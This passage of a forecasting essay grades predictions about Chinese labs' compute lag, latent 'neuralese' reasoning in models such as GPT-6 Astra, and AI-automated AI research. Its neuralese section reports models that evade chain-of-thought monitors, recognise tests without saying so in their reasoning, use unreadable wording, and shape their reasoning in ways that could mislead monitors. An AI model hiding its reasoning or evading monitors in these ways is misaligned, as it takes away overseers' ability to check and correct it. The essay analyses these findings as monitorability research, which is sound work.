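With a lag of four to seven months instead of ten, these labs would be getting two to four times as much out of each unit of compute. That fits Epoch AI's conclusion that efficiency narrows the gap several-fold, but it doesn't show whether the cause is distillation, copied methods or better engineering. The result also depends on using the gap in total compute. Comparing DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run on 33 trillion tokens with Astra's run instead gives a gap of 24-fold to 70-fold, and equal efficiency would then imply a lag of 14 to 19 months.

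### What would happen if access or chip supply changed

If distillation cuts the compute a lab needs to a third, losing it should add about five months to the lag ($\ln 3/\ln 15 \approx 0.41$ years), which is large enough to measure. Forecasters could test this by predicting whether Epoch AI's average lag for the second half of 2027, calculated with the same 5% rule, will exceed seven months. The forecast should count only if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reported by the end of 2026 that they cut the data harvested from their models by at least 90%.

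The last condition matters because labs can switch teachers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have reduced harvesting by 90% to 99%. According to IBTimes UK, The Information then reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to GPT-6 Astra, whose defences were looser. The report relies on anonymous sources, and none of the three companies had confirmed it. If it is right, we can learn little from Anthropic's restrictions alone about what these labs could do without a teacher. The lag estimates don't settle the question either, so the forecast is *undecided*. Epoch AI's estimate rose from 3 months to 4 before the new safeguards could have had much effect, while AISI's fell from 6–10 months to 4–7.

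Chip supply is easier to follow because DeepSeek publishes its models' sizes and training token counts. By the $6ND$ rule, V4-Pro took $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to pre-train, about three times as much as V3 sixteen months earlier. DeepSeek's pre-training compute therefore grew 2.2-fold a year, well below the fivefold trend at the frontier. Moonshot nearly doubled its training compute in half a year, from $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for Kimi K2 to $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for K2.5, but it did so by training the same base model for longer.

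DeepSeek would reach about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2027 at its past rate of growth, or about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ at the frontier's rate. A threshold of $7 \times 10^{25}$ would separate a lab that keeps economising on compute from one that uses new chips for much larger runs. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years because of export controls and the slow growth of China's own chip production, although smuggled or rented chips could help. Supply has not eased so far, and Mediafax reports that the US government announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026, so this forecast is *undecided* too.

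## The forecast that models would stop reasoning in readable text

Competitors can copy a model's reasoning, and labs can check it for signs of trouble, only if the model writes it down. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* forecast that leading models would soon do some of their reasoning without writing. The scenario, by a group of forecasters that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, follows a fictional company named OpenBrain month by month. In March 2027, OpenBrain augments its model's chain of thought with a "higher-bandwidth thought process", in which the model passes long lists of numbers, instead of words, from one step to the next. *AI 2027* calls this "neuralese", though a more neutral name is latent reasoning.

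The forecast's date is less certain than it looks. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to reach general human ability, but their median dates were later, and they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower. In the scenario, OpenBrain also has thousands of AI researchers helping it find the technique. In a note beside the story, the forecasters predicted more plainly that the balance of benefits and drawbacks would look much better for neuralese by April 2027. When they wrote it, they knew of no leading company that used the method in a frontier model.

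### What passes from one step to the next

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, probably around 100 in a frontier model. The top layer produces a vector $h_t$, from which the model calculates the probabilities of the next token. In ordinary generation, the software picks a token $y_t$ and feeds it in at the bottom to start the next step. In latent reasoning, it feeds in the vector itself:

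$$\text{ordinary: } x_{t+1} = \text{Embed}(y_t) \qquad\qquad \text{latent: } x_{t+1} = h_t$$

A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 can carry at most $\log_2 130{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. Microsoft AI's model uses vectors of 6,656 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold about 106,000 bits, or about 6,000 times as much. *AI 2027* says the difference could be more than a thousandfold. Both figures compare capacities, and a model may use only a small part of the capacity it has.

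Later steps can use the model's cached internal states for every earlier token, as well as the tokens themselves. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that this cache holds a lot of information but argues that long calculations still depend on written tokens, because cached information only moves upwards through the layers. What the model computed in layer 40 for one token can influence only layer 41 and above for later tokens, whereas the written token goes back in at layer 1. If a calculation needs 1,000 layers in a row, a 100-layer model has to write at least nine tokens along the way.

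### Why latent reasoning is slower to train

Ordinary pre-training can process a passage's tokens in parallel because all the inputs are available in advance. With latent reasoning, the input to each position is a vector that the model must first compute at the previous position. A passage of 16,384 tokens, the length Microsoft AI used, would take 16,384 steps in a row.

The section on reinforcement learning (RL) assumed that chips run at 40% of their nominal speed when processing tokens in parallel and 5% when processing them one at a time. At those speeds, pre-training one token at a time would take eight times as long. RL would slow down less because only its training step would take longer. That step would go from 15 units of time to 120 while generation stayed at 40, so the total would rise from 55 to 160, a factor of 2.9.

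The AI Futures Project expected the balance to shift partly because, as RL takes up more of training, the part that latent reasoning slows most becomes less important. The project also expected better techniques but did not specify them.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, describes another obstacle in *The Specter Of Neuralese* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He points out that models learn to reason in words partly by reading human reasoning, and humans have left no comparable record of reasoning in vectors. A lab would have to teach models to reason in vectors almost from nothing.

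### The experiments so far

Hao and colleagues at Meta tested the idea in 2024 with a method called Coconut. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, in stages to replace written reasoning steps with vectors. On school mathematics problems, Coconut got about 34% right, compared with 43% for the same model with written reasoning and 16.5% with no reasoning. On a logic test that required searching through linked, invented facts, Coconut scored 97%, compared with about 78% for written reasoning. Reasoning in vectors therefore helped a tiny model, but it didn't consistently match written reasoning.

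Most later work uses a different method, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer. The model runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. In Alexander's example, a model with four layers repeats the middle two, so a token passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. The model has the depth of an eight-layer network but stores only four layers.

Geiping and colleagues trained a recurrent-depth model with 3.5 billion parameters in 2025. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Raschka, who writes about how language models work, traces the idea from the 2018 Universal Transformer to several recent systems. 华尔街见闻's Chinese version of the article, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, lists among these ByteDance's Ouro, Google's Mixture-of-Recursions and Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from 2026.

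| Method | What returns to an earlier layer | When the model writes | Can it train on a whole text in parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | a token | after every pass | yes |
| Looped layers | a vector, a limited number of times | after every set of loops | yes |
| Latent reasoning as in Coconut | a vector, step after step | only after the latent steps | no |

Looping avoids the worst training problem because a looped model behaves like a deeper ordinary model whose layers share parameters. But looped models still write out a chain of thought, so their success doesn't show that vectors can replace text. None of these experiments shows that vectors can do so in a model near the frontier.

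### What OpenAI did with Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. The claim came from one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, said that if the report was true, the model's use of recurrent depth might be the worst development for AI safety to date.

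OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that the model loops, and OpenAI gave Hashim no further detail.

Pachocki's statement implies a limit on how much Astra can compute between tokens. OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, but Alexander assumes 120 layers for the sake of argument, which would give Astra at most 240. To do a calculation that needs 1,000 layers in a row, GPT-4 would have to write at least eight intermediate tokens and Astra at least four. A monitor would have fewer intermediate results to read, but Astra would still need to write text for long calculations.

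Alexander thinks this is no worse for safety than building a model with more layers, which labs have done for years without protest. But Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, warned that OpenAI could keep adding loops until the chain of thought was useless for monitoring, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, which relays a TechCrunch article. A lab that already has a looped model may find it easier to add loops than to build a far deeper network.

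### Unwritten reasoning and unreadable writing

OpenAI has also said that its ability to monitor Astra has "decreased" compared with the previous model, according to Mint's opinion article *Caution*. A model can write out its reasoning and still be hard to monitor, because the text may leave out important steps or use words in odd ways, so the decrease doesn't mean that Astra reasons in vectors.

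OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, including tests of whether Astra can control its chain of thought or evade a monitor. Such tests would make little sense for a model without a written chain of thought. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, also has a written chain of thought. Zvi reports that OpenAI found it better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, but that monitors that see both its reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

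Strange wording appeared well before Astra. In The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research describe reasoning models that use words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" far too often and with unclear meanings. These models still reason in text, even if the text is hard to follow.

Ordinary models also do some reasoning that they don't write down. The same article describes an Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal vectors into English. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test more than 5% of the time. In most of them, the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned this. The translations may be wrong, because Anthropic trained the tool to write text from which another model could reconstruct the vector, not to be truthful. But if they are roughly right, a forecast about "unwritten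 reasoning" came true long ago. *AI 2027* makes a narrower claim about vectors that carry a chain of reasoning from step to step.

Raschka thinks Astra's reasoning is shorter and less monitorable because the model is stronger, not because of looping. In his view, a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. He compares two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Sol. Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

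OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) partly supports him. The company found that base models that predict text better can also solve more problems without written reasoning, so better pre-training alone could make a model harder to monitor. But it also found that "some architectural changes" had the same effect. The summary doesn't specify whether looping is one of them, so Astra's architecture remains a possible cause.

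The study also measured how well models can shape their written reasoning on request, an ability that might help them mislead a monitor. OpenAI found that RL and model-generated training data can increase this ability. But an earlier study that OpenAI took part in found that RL with verifiable rewards reduced it by more than a factor of ten, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026). The effect of RL may depend on the tasks and rewards. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so this measure is only indirect evidence of risk.

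### What pushes labs each way

Labs have a commercial reason to make their models write out less reasoning, since long chains of thought are expensive and looping can get more performance from a smaller model. Inc. Russia reports that in OpenAI's earlier research, a small model that wrote out enough reasoning to match a stronger one was easier to monitor but needed more compute.

Looping also makes each token more expensive. If a model uses twice as many layers per token, a customer with a fixed budget gets about half as many tokens. Nor does repeating a layer give the model more room to store knowledge, as adding a new one would. When Alexander asked Anthropic's Fable model how much a doubling of depth was worth, it answered 0.03 of a GPT generation for looped layers and 0.25 for new ones. These figures are a chatbot's guess, but they fit the view that a few loops are a modest improvement.

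Readable reasoning is also useful to the lab. OpenAI has used it to catch misbehaviour during training, and calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or deploy. A lab that gave up readable reasoning would need other evidence for those arguments. Anthropic's translation tool could eventually provide some, and a lab would then lose less by adopting latent reasoning.

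In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from several leading labs, called the chance to read models' reasoning fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. The paper's 41 authors include Pachocki, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Kokotajlo, so people on both sides of the argument about Astra had signed the same recommendation. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, says the paper asks developers to report changes of this kind.

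The labs' commitments are weaker than a promise to keep reasoning in text. Pachocki said that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. A lab can measure a decline in monitorability and release the model anyway, as OpenAI did with Astra. Competition could weaken such commitments further. According to Mynet, The Information reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed recurrent depth, though this doesn't mean they have adopted it.

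Labs may also be able to restore some of the monitorability that models have lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in every case. The method can't help with reasoning steps that a model never writes.

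The forecast itself might discourage labs from adopting neuralese. In a post about *AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that he hoped researchers deciding whether to build neuralese would remember that choice as the one that doomed humanity in the scenario. If labs hold back for that reason, the forecast will count as wrong partly because researchers took it seriously.

### The forecasters' later assessment

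In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions up to the end of 2025 and found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The grade doesn't cover neuralese, which the scenario placed in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, neuralese would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028. Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* applied the same 65% to the automation of coding, which the scenario also placed in early 2027, and also arrived at 2028.

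The report about Astra then suggested that neuralese might instead be ahead of schedule. Kokotajlo reacted with an expletive. Alexander opened his article by joking that neuralese recurrence had arrived, but he explains Astra's loops more cautiously, as a way to add depth between written tokens. He says that labs can't yet train a model to loop as many times as it needs to solve a problem.

### A question that evidence could settle

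*AI 2027* leaves room for several readings. OpenBrain "augments" its chain of thought, and a few loops per token might count as that. The forecasters also name outcomes that would serve their story equally well, such as models that think in an efficient artificial language, or English reasoning that training has made look harmless. These need questions of their own, or almost any loss of readability would count as a success. A question about latent reasoning could be:

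> By 30 April 2027, will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind have used a model that can run more than 1,000 layers of computation in a row between two written tokens, counting each pass through a repeated layer?

The threshold would exclude Astra, since a model twice as deep as GPT-4 would exceed it only if GPT-4 had over 500 layers. A 100-layer model that fed its final vector back ten times would qualify. So would an ordinary network with more than 1,000 layers, which would be just as hard to monitor. "Used" should include internal use, because OpenBrain keeps its neuralese model in-house. A question restricted to released models could resolve as "no" even if the scenario came true.

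The answer is yes if a technical report, a system card or a named executive confirms such a model by 31 October 2027, and no if all three labs state that none of their models exceeded the limit by then. Pachocki's statement would be enough for the models he described, but not for later ones.

If a lab discloses nothing, the question stays undecided unless another lab's disclosure makes the answer yes. Outsiders could test how many dependent steps a model can complete with its written reasoning switched off, for example by giving it a chain of lookups in which each answer determines the next. A sudden jump in that number would be evidence of latent reasoning, but better pre-training could also cause it. Such a test or an anonymous leak can change a forecaster's probability without settling the question.

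As of December 2026, the forecast that a leading lab would adopt latent reasoning is *undecided*, because the scenario's date hasn't arrived and no frontier lab has confirmed such a model. On the looser reading, in which a few loops per token are enough, OpenAI may have fulfilled the forecast six months early, but this is also *undecided* because the only evidence comes from one anonymous source. The alternatives involving artificial languages or harmless-looking English are *undecided* too, because a decline in OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra doesn't show that either has happened.

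## Using AI systems to do AI research

In *AI 2027*, thousands of AI systems working as researchers help the fictional lab OpenBrain develop neuralese. Real labs have begun to give research work to their models, though people still direct it, and OpenAI has set dates for automating more of it. How much a lab could gain from this automation depends on how it spends its research budget, most of which doesn't go to the training runs that outsiders try to measure.

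### Where research compute goes

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much three developers spent on the final training runs of released models.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
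| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

The OpenAI estimate relies on press reports. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending in their listing documents, but not how much of it went to final runs. So Denain and Wu took each released model's training compute, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it into dollars using the same method as the earlier check on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cost.

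The article assumes that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3. Within those ranges, the most expensive run costs 4.7 times as much as the cheapest for the same number of FLOP. The assumption for RL is less clear, because the article gives 5% to 20% of peak speed in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's filing covers the company's fees to outside compute providers but not its own hardware, so Z.ai's true share may be below 12.3%.

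These are also shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If final runs take 10% of the money at 30% utilisation and everything else runs at 15%, final runs account for

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.15} \approx 18\%$$

of the FLOP, which is still a minority.

If a lab spends $10 of every $100 of research compute on final runs and the other $90 on experiments, halving the cost of the final runs saves $5, while getting the same results from half as much experimental work saves $45. AI systems could reduce the experimental work needed by choosing better experiments or by finding bugs before a run starts. But they may also propose and run many more experiments, in which case the lab would need more chips.

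### What labs hand over

Coding is the research task that labs delegate most widely to AI models, but models now run experiments too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new Claude model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gain depends on how slow the program was at the start, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training.

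In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap the strong model closed between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model would reach with correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

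OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of its coding agents by type of work. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. Several teams that held sessions to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance drop, and one team has stopped holding them.

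Models also build tasks for RL, as they do at DeepSeek and Cursor, and help train other models. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. According to Axios, OpenAI also said that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had trained with other models in a significant supervising role. Supervising could mean anything from watching for failed runs to grading Astra's answers.

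### How the labs measure it

Each company has chosen its own measure, and the numbers can't be compared with one another.

| Company | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | lines of code merged into production that it can attribute to Claude | over 80% in May 2026 |
| Google | new code that AI generates | 75% |
| Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
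| OpenAI | agents' running time per day of human research work, in 8-hour days | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 |

Anthropic's figure for code is fairly cautious, because the company can't trace every line Claude wrote and some of the remaining lines come from other software rather than people. Its leaders put the figure at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

But lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

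The share of research that Claude leads is closer to what forecasters want to know. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026) explains that this share covers work in which people supervise only the general direction. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they may have overstated the share. If they overstated it equally in both months, the sharp rise is still informative even though the 26% figure is too high.

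OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measures running time, so a day an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as a day it spends solving a problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes that the figure reflects how much work researchers hand over to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

Labs' use of AI systems for coding and experiments is *confirmed* by their own documents. Whether these systems can do the work of a researcher is a separate question, and OpenAI has given dates for reaching that point.

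### The research intern of September 2026

Sam Altman set two goals in October 2025. eWeek reports that he predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. According to *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026), the intern was supposed to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

The description changed over the following year. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The task length was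 the same as in March, but the definition no longer included the word "autonomous".

OpenAI's evidence comes from requests that its researchers made to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. Even if agents had succeeded at 80% of tasks of that length, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help.

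A task of a few days is at least three times as long as the longest of these, and the text of OpenAI's post gives no success rate for tasks of that length. The results also exclude sessions with an uncertain outcome, so the published rates are too high if success is harder to judge on difficult tasks.

The forecast is *confirmed* under OpenAI's definition, because that definition allows for human direction and doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. It is *undecided* under the March wording, because agents completed some tasks without help but nobody had said how many an "autonomous" intern should complete.

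### A forecaster who also grades the result

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. OpenAI also controlled much of the outcome, since it could assign more people and chips to the project. The forecast could still be useful, because a company's plan can be good evidence of what it will do, as long as somebody else can check whether it has done it.

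Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that the company has reached its goal. The company announces success 95% of the time if it has and 50% of the time if it hasn't. After an announcement, the probability that it really has succeeded is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.74$$

If an independent judge would wrongly announce success only 10% of the time, the same announcement raises the probability to 0.93. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate why a self-graded success should change a forecaster's mind less than an independently judged one.

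It isn't obvious which way OpenAI would want to err. A company may want customers and investors to think it is ahead. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that on the same weekend, Jakub Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Evidence of fast progress also supports that appeal.

Outside review can help even when the company supplies the data. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, and its evidence included a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's report treated one respondent as having answered a question they had never directly answered, and METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

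### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested how well an AI system could do AI research, without relying on a lab's own assessment. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was built for. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 in usage credit, and rented GPUs for each question. The researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results.

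The human reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on tabular data a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but dropped them after small and unconvincing tests. In the personas study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

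The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments with almost no human help. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The forecasters predicted the quality of the research more accurately. Their median probability for a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance was 30%, which gives a Brier score of 0.09 for each of the two rejections.

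Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time, although the low scores make bad luck a less likely explanation. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but the experiments came too early to include GPT-6 Astra.

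The agents that closed 97% of the gap at Anthropic could check each idea against a score, while the agents in these two studies had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Anthropic's own data suggest the same weakness. At 129 points in research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the person's 64% of the time. At 127 points where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

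Labs may not need much open-ended research, though. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work its models do well. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much of frontier development consists of such work.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

If AI systems improve AI research, better research should produce better systems, which improve research further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this loop has to be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. They measure ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. In simplified notation, their condition is

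$$r \times e \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point. The return to research, $r$, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The last number converts better algorithms back into ability, since doubling efficiency adds about $6.5 \times \ln 2 \approx 4.5$ points. If the product is above 1, each one-point gain eventually leads to a further gain of more than one point.

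Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown threefold a year, so $r = 1$. The loop then sustains itself if $e$ is above $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$. To estimate $e$, they take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

$$e \approx \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

The product is therefore about 0.56, just over half of what is needed. Research productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over those 16 points, instead of fourfold.

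This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure raises $r$ to about 2.1 and the product to 1.18, so the loop would already sustain itself. If instead the true productivity gain was twofold, the product is only 0.28. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower $r$. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The estimate of $e$ is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the current value is higher.

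Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas a product of 0.56 implies that it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his case. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. He also argues that each further gain in ability will speed up research by less and require more compute and money, and in September he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

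Anthropic similarly found no sustained doubling of its own pace that month. But within a few months, Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Anthropic had acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. METR also examined data from inside the company. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration of late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

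If both figures are right, Anthropic's pace without that contribution from AI would be about 1.2 times its earlier pace instead of twice. But METR's 80% is a guess, and METR measured progress on Anthropic's internal index using data that aren't public. Epoch AI's public index grew steadily by about 14 points a year up to September 2026. It is therefore still unclear whether AI has sustainably doubled the pace of research at any lab.

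### Why wide adoption can come before faster progress

A lack of visible acceleration wouldn't show that automation has failed. If a share $f$ of research work becomes $k$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Suppose coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it eight times faster. Research overall becomes only 1.5 times faster, and even instant coding would make it only 1.7 times faster. If AI systems later make 90% of the work eight times faster, research becomes 4.7 times faster. A lab could therefore have AI write nearly all its code for a year or two with only a modest gain in research speed, and then speed up quickly.

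This formula is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into this problem, because Claude writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time. It also names compute as a constraint, which faster coding does little to relieve. Its researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but the company also had more compute by then, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

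A forecaster can use the bottleneck argument to excuse a failed forecast indefinitely, since some bottleneck will always remain. Anyone who relies on the argument should say in advance which part of the work is holding back progress and when that will change.

### What outsiders could check by March 2028

OpenAI describes its second goal as an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Without a stated level of performance, the company could again decide afterwards what counts. Kirgis and colleagues' method offers a stricter test:

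> By 31 March 2028, will an OpenAI system have worked on the research questions of ten unpublished AI papers, with no human help after the start, and written at least five papers that the original researchers would accept?

An independent group would have to choose the ten papers in advance and publish every review by 30 June 2028. If nobody runs the test, the question stays undecided. Testing ten papers separates good systems from bad ones much better than testing two. A system with a 25% chance of acceptance on each paper would pass about 8% of the time, while one with a 60% chance would pass about 83%.

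OpenAI could also repeat its September analysis for tasks lasting several days and publish the share that agents complete without intervention. Using the same classifier and rules would make the results comparable. A panel of outside researchers could check a sample of the classifier's judgments.

To track the pace of progress, forecasters could ask whether the best score on Epoch AI's index will rise by at least 28 points in the twelve months to March 2028, twice the recent rate. Such a rise wouldn't prove that AI research agents caused it, because labs may also have used much more compute. To separate the two explanations, Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish the training compute of new models and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents.

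Some of this may come from company filings. Denain and Wu expect OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to go public, which could reveal research spending at a much larger scale than the Chinese filings did. Governments could also require reports. InfoCom describes a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others to make labs disclose the share of research they automate, their rate of progress and how they allocate research spending. It would also place auditors inside the companies.

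More data may not end the disagreement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observes that experts can interpret the same evidence differently because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. A forecast with a date and a probability at least commits them to a specific claim. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superintelligent system that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is *undecided*, because the date hasn't arrived and the company hasn't said how well its automated researcher has to perform.
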